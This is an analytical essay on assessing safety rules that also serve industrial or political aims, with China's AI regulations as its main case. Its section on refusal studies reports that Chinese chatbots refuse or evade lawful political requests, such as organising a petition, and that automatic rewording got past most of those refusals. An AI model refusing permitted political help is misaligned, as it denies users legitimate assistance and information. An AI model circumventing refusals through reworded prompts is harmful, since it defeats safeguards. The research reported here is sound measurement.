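# Judging AI safety regulation that also serves industrial or political aims

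## How a safety rule can serve other aims

Governments use safety regulation to try to prevent harm from medicines, cars, banks and power stations, and in the last few years they have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. Many safety rules are *mixed-purpose*, meaning that their supporters defend them on safety grounds but they also serve a commercial, industrial or political aim. The term is neutral, since a mixed-purpose rule may protect people very well or hardly at all.

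To judge a safety rule that also serves other aims, we need to know its *safety value*, which is the harm it prevents compared with the *baseline*, the situation without the rule. People who argue about these rules often skip this question and argue about each other's motives. They do this especially often in AI policy, where governments write safety rules for an industry they also want to promote or control, and where some of the largest companies have asked for regulation.

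The second aim is usually one of three kinds. The most familiar is protecting established firms (*incumbents*) from firms trying to enter the market (*entrants*). For example, the US Food and Drug Administration requires proof that a new medicine is safe and effective. The economist Sam Peltzman points out that large companies can bear the cost of that proof far more easily than small innovators can, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

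Another aim is control over speech or over particular firms. England's Licensing of the Press Act of 1662 required printers to get official approval for a book before printing it, and Parliament presented the act as a defence against sedition and treason. The act also capped the number of master printers, which benefited established printers, so one rule can easily serve more than one of these aims. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces a recurring pattern of wonder, fear and then legislation from the printing press through comic books and video games to ChatGPT. However, Dickinson argues against new technology laws and chooses historical examples to support that case.

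Governments also use safety rules to steer industry. From 1959 the United States set quotas on oil imports, officially so that it would have enough petroleum of its own in a war. The quotas also supported American oil companies. The Chicago economist George Stigler estimated in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that they cost the country $5 billion or more a year. He argued that a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas gave to refiners.

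### Stigler's theory, and the bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler used the oil quotas to support a broader claim that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can, and an industry can use that power to seek cash, limits on new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, or official prices. Limits on new rivals have an advantage over cash, because a subsidy draws in newcomers who want a share of it. Stigler's example of such a limit was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator at the time, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

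Voters put up with this because each consumer loses only a little and has no good reason to study the matter, while a few producers have a great deal at stake, know what they want, and can organise to get it.

Economists came to call this *regulatory capture*, although Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Capture here means industry influence that turns a policy away from the public interest, whether the policy becomes too weak or becomes a barrier to rivals.

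The claim has not held up well as a general law. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) collects essays by admirers and critics for its fiftieth anniversary. Peltzman, an admirer, concedes that industries have fought too many new regulations for the theory to explain how regulation begins. They resisted the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls Stigler's claim false, "even a kind of fairy tale". Sunstein is defending rules he had a hand in, but companies have opposed enough rules to support his point. The narrower claim that survives is that once a regulation exists, the industry under it will have a large say in how it works.

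In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer regulator, recalls his earlier work reviewing proposed regulations for the government. He had expected companies to beg for relief from the regulations. Some did, but others were afraid that the reviewers would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

The explanation takes its name from laws in the American South that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, a Protestant denomination, campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, a 1999 restatement of the theory, Yandle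 writes that neither is enough alone.

That later article also observes that the two groups want different things from the same law. A bootlegger would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, only a ban on legal *sales*. So signs of a commercial interest tend to be in the details of a rule, even if the principle comes entirely from the Baptists.

### Motive and effect

Both theories try to explain why a rule exists, not whether it works. A rule's motive and effect can combine in four ways, and there is a familiar example of each.

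| | The rule protects people | The rule is useless or does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Public-spirited motive** | Rear-view cameras in new cars (United States, 2014) | The first flameproof children's sleepwear (United States, 1970s) |
| **Self-interested motive** | Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, with DuPont's support (1987) | Truck weight limits that depended on railway stations (Texas and Louisiana, early 1930s) |

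The backup camera rule is the simplest case. Carmakers fought it, and the government expected it to cost more than $600 million a year, so it was hardly a gift to the industry. It carried out a law that Congress had named after Cameron Gulbransen, a small boy whose father had accidentally backed over him. A camera shows the driver ground that the mirrors miss, so it is easy to believe that the rule protects people. Regulators, including Sunstein, judged that its benefits outweigh its cost.

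The sleepwear rule was a response to children being burned. The US government gave makers of nightclothes for children up to six until the end of July 1973 to make their products flameproof, and Retro Report describes how they turned to a flame retardant called brominated Tris to comply. In April 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned children's clothes containing it, citing a two-year feeding study by the National Cancer Institute that had linked the chemical to cancer in animals (CPSC, 1977). The table simplifies this case, because the treated pyjamas probably did prevent some burns and the standard stayed in force after the chemical was banned. When the CPSC later amended the standard, loose-fitting sleepwear still had to resist flame, and parents could choose polyester and other fabrics that do so without treatment. The failure was that companies met the rule by using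 a chemical that nobody had properly tested first.

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted restrictions for years, then supported international limits in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that profit was a major reason. The price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on government limits. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market" (quoted in Dialogue Earth). Profit was not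 the only reason, since DuPont's own scientists had found in 1986 that growing CFC production would thin the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tried.

Whatever the mix of aims behind them, the limits worked. The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The Antarctic ozone hole was unusually large in 2026 because of the weather, but NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, reports that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. NOAA also reports that the ozone layer is on course to recover later this century.

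The truck limits are an example from Stigler. Heavy trucks damage roads, so there is a legitimate reason to limit their weight. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds on a truck that served just one. Serving a second station doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road, but it does let the truck compete with the railway.

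Stigler also compared truck limits across the states and found stricter ones where rail journeys were short and trucks therefore threatened the railways most. This evidence is weaker because rules made purely in the public interest could produce the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese report this objection from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who notes that thinly populated states have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. The objection doesn't apply to the Texas and Louisiana limits, because those rules explicitly mention railway stations.

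The table simplifies by giving each rule a single motive, but real rules have many backers, whose motives can differ. DuPont was on the same side as diplomats and environmental groups who wanted only to protect the ozone layer, a coalition that Maxwell and Briscoe call "the green and the greedy".

### Two errors

The ozone treaty shows what the public could lose if a rule were dismissed because somebody profits from it. Sunstein gives the example of a company that already fits a safety feature and lobbies for a law requiring its rivals to fit it too. The company gains, and the public may gain as well, but only the law's costs and benefits can settle whether it does. Stigler's theory can lead people to dismiss such rules too quickly because, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe, it assumes without showing that private and public interests conflict.

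An essay on AI from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, comes close to this error. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers, and concludes that private arrangements may govern AI better than new regulation. The essay gives sensible reasons to expect that compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms. But apart from suggesting that fears of job losses may be overstated, it does not estimate the harm that the rules might prevent. Without such an estimate, the presence of a coalition cannot show that a rule is bad.

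The opposite error is to accept a rule because the hazard it names is real. Yandle's example is the 1977 Clean Air Act. Smoke from coal-fired power stations is a real hazard, but the Act required every new coal-fired plant in the United States to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that cleans the exhaust, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Groups tied to high-sulphur coal in the East celebrated, and so did most environmental groups. Yandle gives no emissions figures, so the example does not show whether the air got cleaner, but it does show how a real danger can help a badly designed rule become law.

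A rule can also protect the public and entrench incumbents at the same time. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make American banks safer, and Peltzman argues that the cost of compliance drove many small banks out of business. Small banks had been disappearing for decades before that, so the reforms cannot be the whole cause, but an assessment of them should still consider both effects.

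### What motive can still tell

Motive still matters because it helps predict what will happen to a rule after it passes. The people who profit from a rule will be involved when officials work out the details. DuPont, for example, supported phasing out CFCs but wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the US Environmental Protection Agency was pressing for 10. Yandle's warning signs include stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing firms (grandfather clauses), and rules that prescribe a technology when they could have set a target.

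The motive behind a rule is also a clue to how officials will enforce it. A government that wanted leverage over certain companies has a reason to practise *selective enforcement*, applying a general rule to some of those it covers but not to others in the same position.

Whoever gains from a rule will fight to keep it, which makes the rule harder to amend. Peltzman saw this in 1971, when he served on a Nixon administration committee that tried to loosen the regulation of trucks and railways. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the change. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that his members were frightened, and the plan died. Ford revived it as president a few years later, when inflation was high and the railways were costing the government billions, and Congress eventually enacted all of it. The beneficiaries of a rule may therefore delay its repeal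 for a long time and still fail to prevent it.

### The steps of an assessment

An assessor can avoid both errors by considering a rule's purpose early, for clues about where to look, and judging the rule only after estimating its effects.

1. Divide the rule into its *provisions*, the single duties, bans, powers and exemptions inside it. China's crackdown on its internet platforms from 2020 to 2022, for instance, took in antitrust fines, data-security reviews and limits on children's gaming, which need separate judgments.
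2. Look for evidence of what each provision is for, in its wording and history as well as in what officials say about it.
3. If anyone alleges regulatory capture, test the allegation. A company's support for a rule is not proof, and neither is its profit.
4. Estimate the harm that each provision prevents, measured against the baseline. Part of this is checking its *fit*, or how closely it covers the hazard it names without missing dangerous cases or catching harmless ones.
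5. Estimate the burden on competitors, including entrants that never start because of the rule.
6. Reach a verdict on each provision, and only then on the rule as a whole. Some provisions may deserve to stay while others need rewriting or repeal.

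## Dividing a rule into its parts, with China's AI rules as the example

The first step in judging a mixed-purpose rule is to list its provisions. A part can reasonably count as a separate provision if the government could repeal it and leave the rest working. For each provision, the assessor writes down the stated hazard, the people who would be safer if the provision worked, and the steps by which its duty should reduce the harm.

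Writing out the chain of steps from a requirement to its goal takes the most effort and usually teaches the most. Suppose a provision requires companies to label AI-made videos to protect people from fraud. For this to work, the company must attach the label, and the viewer must notice it and then doubt a video that would otherwise have fooled them. A fraudster can defeat the provision by cropping out the label or using software that never adds one. So the provision probably protects people better against careless sharing than against fraud.

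Sometimes an entry is blank or looks odd. An exemption doesn't name a hazard, and a duty to spread the government's message mainly protects the government. These provisions aren't necessarily bad, since an exemption may spare people who pose no danger, but they need a closer look.

China's AI rules are a good test of this method because they mix many aims. The country's rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or products a user sees, require companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and to protect couriers' pay and rest. Judging these rules as a whole means either accepting the propaganda to keep the courier protections or dismissing those protections as propaganda.

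Giving a single verdict on all the rules also makes it easy to mistake evidence about one provision for evidence about another. Chinese chatbots refuse many political requests, which suggests that their developers take political duties seriously, but these refusals are not evidence of whether a delivery company lets its couriers rest.

The Chinese language makes the bundling easier because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A rule about *anquan* can cover both a chatbot's bad medical advice and a threat to the Communist Party.

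### The five rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted most of these rules, and its central job has always been to control online content. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) broke the first two rules into their parts and traced the parts to their origins. Sheehan found that worries about online content prompted both rules, and that journalists, academics and companies then reshaped them.

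The recommendation rules took effect in March 2022. Their history begins with Toutiao, a news app that by 2016 had become the most popular in China by showing readers whatever interested them. Its founder told a business magazine that it needed no editor-in-chief. The party had always been able to hold some person responsible for giving a story prominence, but at Toutiao an algorithm made that decision. After more than a year of criticism in the state press, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks in April 2018.

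The provisions for couriers have a different history. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps set routes and deadlines that put couriers in danger. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules included protections for workers scheduled by algorithms.

The second set of rules, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Public alarm began in 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another in a clip from an old television drama. Companies must label synthetic content, review what users ask for and what the software produces, and remind users who edit someone's face to get that person's consent. They must also carry out a security assessment if the content might touch on national security or "the nation's image".

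The Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. Article 4 itself needs dividing, because it requires providers to uphold core socialist values and also to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, protect people's health and privacy, and make their services more accurate. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in China, so they do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI internally.

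In March 2025 Chinese regulators adopted rules that require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The rules took effect that September.

The last of the five is a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect in November 2025 and sets out how companies should test a generative AI service. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the 2024 document on which the standard builds had already set the benchmark for the article 17 assessment.

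### Sorting the provisions

The table applies the three questions to the main provisions and sorts them by the aim they most plainly serve.

| Provision | Hazard it names | Who would be safer | How the duty should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political content control** | | | |
| Promote "positive energy" and adjust top searches by hand (2022) | News feeds that drift from official values | The party, which keeps its hold on the news | Staff overrule the algorithm |
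| Uphold core socialist values (2023, article 4) | Output that challenges the political system | The party and the state | Developers filter data and train models to refuse |
| **Protection of users and workers** | | | |
| Let users switch off recommendations and delete their tags (2022) | Intrusive personalisation | App users | Users opt out |
| Protect the pay and rest of workers whom an algorithm schedules (2022) | Exhausting or dangerous schedules | Couriers and other gig workers | Companies loosen deadlines |
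| Ban unreasonable price differences based on personal traits (2022) | Overcharging | Shoppers | Companies stop using the data this way |
| **More than one aim** | | | |
| Label AI-generated content (2023 and 2025) | Deception | Viewers, and a state that wants to trace content | Viewers doubt what they see, and platforms can detect it |
| Assess and file a service before launch (2023, article 17) | Services that could sway opinion | Depends on what the regulator checks | The regulator holds back a service that fails |
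| **Support for industry** | | | |
| Leave out internal use and research (2023, article 2) | None | Nobody directly; developers save money | Companies avoid the duties |

Labelling rules are hard to classify as either a safety measure or a political one. A label can protect a pensioner from a fake video of a grandchild in trouble, and it can help officials trace a video they object to. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) groups the labelling rules with a plan for state-run digital identities and treats both as part of a strategy to centralise control over AI output and data. That seems right about the state's interest, but the labels can still protect people from fraud.

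Only one row supports industry outright. The CAC gave industry more support by loosening or removing requirements in the generative AI measures between the draft of April 2023 and the final text three months later, as Zhang documents in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The draft made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of what their models produced, but under the final text they only have to take appropriate measures. The draft also gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content, and the final text drops the deadline.

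Some of the changes simply fixed a requirement that no developer could meet, which was to guarantee the truth of everything in a training set. Singer and Sheehan call that demand "effectively impossible". They also report that Chinese scholars argued publicly for changes, while Baidu, which had just released its own chatbot, lobbied quietly.

### What the national standard tests

The standard is the clearest guide to what a company has to do because it includes numbers. An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and output, sorted into five groups that closely follow the five points of article 4.

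| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum blocked keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | None |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 | None |
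| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 | None |

Three of the 31 risks are explicitly political: incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or damage to national unity and social stability. Three more in the same group are broad enough for officials to use politically: extremism, "false and harmful information", and anything else the law prohibits. So between a tenth and a fifth of the list is political, depending on how officials read the vague items. Most of the list covers harms that would worry regulators in any country.

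A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with the highest minimum quotas for the group that contains the political risks. The company then draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks in both human and software checks.

A second test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the socialist values and discrimination groups, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It writes another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

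Suppose a company meets each of these minimums exactly, and its chatbot breaks the rules on only one subject. If the chatbot gives a violating answer to every question on the seven rights-of-others risks, it fails 140 of the 2,000 questions, or 7%. It still passes the 90% test, and the refusal test doesn't cover those risks. If it instead fails every question on the three political risks, it gets 7.5% wrong and passes the first test, but it also misses 60 of the 500 refusals, or 12%, and fails the second.

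The pass marks are much stricter on political failures than on failures that hurt a particular person, though a company may write more questions on privacy or health than the minimum. The standard also protects people in ways that the question bank doesn't measure. Companies need consent to train on personal data, and the setting that keeps users' chats out of training must be no more than four clicks away. Services for children must let guardians limit how long the children use them.

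It is unclear whether companies meet all of this. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models often. The standard's drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

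### How often Chinese models refuse political requests

Researchers have measured political refusals in several ways, with results that look inconsistent until one checks what they asked.

In June 2023 Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compiled 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media. They compared the answers of four Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, with those of five models from outside China, including GPT-4. Their article, *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), reports that the Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and were inaccurate more often. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of the questions and the Western ones at most 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political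 alignment*. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality or caution cannot fully explain it.

Refusal rates are much lower across a broader range of subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between GPT-5 at 1.2% and GPT-4.1 at 3.9%. But it refused most often on Chinese subjects, such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, so someone who used it for homework or recipes might never notice.

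A refusal isn't always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study in which models were asked about political figures in several languages, counted some answers as refusals when the model had only said it did not know the person. In that study, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often in Arabic, which one would not expect from censorship aimed at readers in China.

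*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful design. It uses requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request has three versions, about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differ only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Any difference in refusals must therefore come from the place.

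| Developers | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the requests supported the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people for a pro-government cause, compared with 23.6% of requests to write something pro-government. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors are more concerned about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

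These results have limits. Liu and colleagues also used a separate set of harmful requests to test whether Chinese models were stricter than American ones about politics in particular, and the difference could easily have been chance. When they repeated the main experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and the foreign country fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often evaded without openly refusing. Evasive answers made up 23% of political replies in Chinese and 2% in English, so a study that counts only refusals will understate the restriction in Chinese.

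The experiment also cannot show that Chinese regulation is the cause, as Liu and colleagues say. The American models were warier of requests about China too. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, raises a similar concern about models that no Chinese regulator approves. It compared ten commercial models, nearly all American, on identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. Some American models acted as if the restrictions applied to users abroad, as Fortune (2026) reports. The cause of that pattern in American models, perhaps their training data, may also explain part of it in Chinese ones.

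Even so, regulation is very likely a large part of the explanation. The Chinese models' gap is much bigger, it appears on the subjects the written rules cover, and a company has to satisfy the regulator on those subjects before it can launch. The political provisions therefore seem to change what chatbots do. This mostly harms the public, because people lose help with lawful activity and get worse information about their own country. The restriction is also easy to get around. When Liu and colleagues used software to reword English requests that the Chinese models had refused, 74.5% of the reworded requests succeeded.

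The 5% limit on wrongful refusals does not seem to protect political criticism, probably because companies write the test questions themselves and have little reason to include a request to criticise the government.

### What the algorithm register achieves

If an algorithm could influence public opinion, companies must file it in the CAC's register. The recommendation rules created the register, and the later rules extended it. By November 2025 it held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). Generative AI accounted for nearly 88% of the entries.

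The two registers share a name but work very differently. The British one covers government departments, publishes its entries in a searchable database and does not stop any system from being used. China's covers companies, and a service that fails to register may not launch. Some app stores now require a registration number. Companies must submit a security self-assessment, and for a large model they must also submit keyword lists and test questions and go through rounds of testing with local CAC offices. The public sees little more than each algorithm's name, owner and stated purpose, in Word files that the CAC releases from time to time.

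So the register gives officials an overview of the industry and a point at which they can refuse approval, but it gives the public very little. Pi and colleagues did not try to measure whether it reduces harm, and they doubt that officials can check everything companies send them. Singer and Sheehan report that when CAC teams audited AI services, they focused strongly on whether the services answered politically sensitive questions acceptably.

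The register also serves industrial policy. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for each registered algorithm. Filings of generative AI services with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan take the rise as a sign that the regulator had grown confident that companies could control their chatbots. Filings could also have risen because far more companies had a chatbot to file.

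### Do the rules protect the public?

Zhang, a law professor writing in 2024, argues that China's generative AI measures and local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". In Zhang's view, they mainly serve to signal what the leadership wants. Chinese officials and judges have wide discretion and watch for such signals, so a new law matters as a signal as well as through its penalties. After two years of fines and investigations against internet companies, investors feared more. By publicly softening a draft, the CAC signaled to them that the advocates of growth had won.

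The drafting history supports this argument well. The argument is also strong where duties only repeat older law. For example, the measures forbid providers to infringe intellectual property in training data but do not say what counts as infringement. Zhang's charge is therefore partly that the protective provisions are empty, and the way to check it is to divide the rule into its parts.

The recommendation rules do better on this check. Singer and Sheehan found that the rules pushed platforms to add a visible switch that lets users turn recommendations off. They also found that many provisions were too vague to enforce, such as the duty to spread positive energy. So vagueness weakened some of the political provisions as well as the protective ones. Sheehan's history of the courier provisions is evidence that at least part of the rules answered a real public complaint, although it does not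 show that couriers are safer.

Zhang's article also came before the 2025 standard, which made several vague duties specific, such as by setting the four-click limit. The standard does not show whether anyone enforces these duties.

A forum held by DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, offered a different reading before the generative AI measures existed. A contributor from the Asia Society Policy Institute argued that China's censorship campaigns since 2020 followed the party's usual pattern of control and were largely unrelated to its technology rules, which responded to a problem that every country faces. A lecturer at Leiden University saw substantive goals in the wider campaign against internet companies, including financial stability and fair competition. But an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China thought it very uncertain how officials would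 supervise algorithms in practice.

The distinction between censorship and technology regulation is useful, but the algorithm rules contain both. They were originally meant to control content, as Sheehan shows, and the courier protections were added later. Classifying the whole text as only one or the other would miss part of what it does.

Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between Zhang's view and the more favourable ones:

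- **Enforcement by provision.** If the CAC holds back services over privacy or discrimination about as readily as over politics, the protective provisions are real. The CAC publishes the filings it approves, so outsiders cannot easily count the ones it turned down or learn why.
- **Outcomes for the people named in the rules.** Accident rates, pay and delivery deadlines for couriers before and after March 2022 would show whether their provision did anything. So would the number of users who have switched recommendations off.
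- **Investors' behaviour.** If the 2023 measures worked mainly as a signal, money should have moved towards Chinese AI companies soon after July 2023, beyond what the worldwide excitement about chatbots would explain.

On the evidence so far, Zhang seems mostly right about the generative AI measures, where the known audits focus on politics and the protective duties are limited. Zhang's argument is weaker for the recommendation rules, which gave users and workers specific rights.

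### Whether the rules reach catastrophic risks

None of the 31 risks in the standard is catastrophic. The list does not mention help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or an AI system that escapes human control. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent might count as endangering national security or somebody's health, but the standard does not require providers to test whether a model can explain this. Providers must also check their models for hidden backdoors and prepare emergency measures, which are useful practices for any developer.

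The larger gap is in which services the rules cover. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion, so a weak chatbot with an audience needs approval, while a very capable model without one may not. Because article 2 excludes internal use, a company could train a dangerous model and run it in its own laboratories without filing anything under these measures. Excluding internal use makes sense if the hazard is what the public reads, but it misses some of the most important cases if the hazard is what a model can do.

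Zhang expects Chinese leaders to act decisively once a danger is clear, because a disaster would damage their legitimacy, but fears that by then it may be too late. Some work on catastrophic risk has begun outside the binding rules. Around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, sixteen companies announced safety commitments similar to those developers elsewhere had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A few weeks later, Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan also report official interest in monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The CAC could address catastrophic risks by adding dangerous capabilities to its existing pre-launch tests, but it would also need to bring internal models under the rules.

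## Finding out what a rule is for

After dividing a rule into provisions, an assessor needs to find out what each one is for. This can be difficult because officials seldom admit to a second aim, and the reasons they give in public are usually respectable. Judges often face the same problem, because some laws forbid governments to act for certain purposes. For example, a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect health, but it may not use health as an excuse to shelter its own producers.

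Judges cannot observe motives directly, so they look at evidence anyone can check: what the rule covers, what it leaves out, how officials adopted it, and whom they enforce it against. They then ask whether a government with only the stated aim would have acted this way.

### How trade law reads a rule's design

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets governments break its ordinary rules to protect public morals, or the life and health of people, animals and plants. But they must not do so in a way that amounts to unjustifiable discrimination or "a disguised restriction on international trade".

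The best-known method for spotting protectionism comes from a tax case. Japan taxed whisky several times as heavily as shochu, a spirit that Japanese distillers make, and trade rules forbid internal taxes that protect domestic producers. In *Japan–Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that judges did not have to sort through the legislators' many reasons and could usually find protection in "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure". Whisky and shochu competed for the same drinkers, the tax gap was large, and import duties made it hard for foreign shochu to enter Japan, so the tax favoured Japanese distillers.

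A separate WTO agreement also requires governments to base measures on food safety and animal and plant health on a scientific assessment of the risk. The European Community had banned beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. In *EC–Hormones* (1998) the Appellate Body ruled against Europe, mainly because its studies covered the cancer risk of hormones in general rather than residues in meat from treated cattle. The judges added that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists, but the science has to address the risk the rule is about.

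The same ruling also shows that weak science behind a rule can be a sign of public fear as well as of protectionism. A lower panel had concluded that the ban was a disguised trade restriction, partly because Europe allowed farmers to give pigs other growth-promoting drugs that might cause cancer. The Appellate Body agreed that this difference was arbitrary but rejected the conclusion, citing Europeans' fear of hormones after scandals over illegal use and the Community's wish for one rule across its whole market.

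Exemptions were the problem in two later cases. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones and so add to waste. Dengue-carrying mosquitoes breed in water that collects in old tyres, and burning tyres give off toxic smoke. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007) the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary for health. But Brazil exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur, and Brazilian courts were letting companies import used tyres to retread at home. The Appellate Body said that an exemption needs a reason connected to the aim of the rule, however small the quantities, and so disagreed with a lower panel that had excused the Mercosur exemption because few tyres came in under it.

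Brazil exempted Mercosur countries because it had lost a case before a Mercosur tribunal. That reason had nothing to do with mosquitoes, so the exemption failed the test, but an exemption can undercut a rule, as this one did, without being much of a sign of bad faith.

The European Union's 2009 ban on seal products had a similar flaw. The EU defended it on moral grounds, because many Europeans objected to the cruelty of seal hunts, and in *EC–Seal Products* (2014) the Appellate Body accepted this as a legitimate aim. The ban exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, although those hunts can cause seals the same pain. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the exemption, and most of Canada's and Norway's did not. The judges found that the EU had not reconciled the exemption with its concern for seals, and the EU later tightened the exemption's conditions.

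### How American courts read the record

American constitutional law has a similar set of tools, and three Supreme Court decisions from 1977 supply most of them.

*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* concerned a Chicago suburb of 64,000 people, only 27 of whom were black. The village refused to rezone a plot for subsidised housing that would have been racially mixed. The Court held that a law's unequal effect on racial groups is not usually enough to make it unconstitutional, and that the challenger must show a discriminatory purpose. It listed the kinds of evidence that could help:

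- how heavily the decision falls on one group;
- the historical background;
- the events that led up to the decision;
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the considerations that usually decide such cases;
- what the decision-makers said at the time, including in minutes and reports.

The village won. It had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959, long before the developer arrived, and it had applied its zoning policy consistently. A court can therefore use the list to clear a government as well as to find against it.

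*Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* concerned a North Carolina rule that closed containers of apples carry either the federal grade or no grade. Washington, the country's largest apple producer, had its own grades, which were at least as strict as the federal ones, and its growers had to remove them. North Carolina said it wanted to protect shoppers from confusion. But the rule allowed containers with no grade, which gave shoppers no information about quality, and shoppers rarely see the containers anyway. North Carolina could also have let growers print their state's grade beside the federal one.

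There was some evidence that North Carolina's apple growers had sponsored the law. The Court mentioned it but decided the case without finding a protectionist motive, because the law fit its stated purpose poorly and a milder alternative was available.

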